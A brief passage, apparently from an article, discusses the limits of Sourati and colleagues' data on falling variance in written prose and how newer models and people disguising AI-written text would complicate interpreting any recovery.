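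Sourati and colleagues' data end in November 2024, so they can't show whether people are now avoiding AI-sounding prose. If this has become common since then, variance should have stopped falling or begun to recover. Even a recovery would be hard to interpret, because newer models may also write in more varied ways, and a detector that looks for predictable text would miss AI text that people had learned to disguise.
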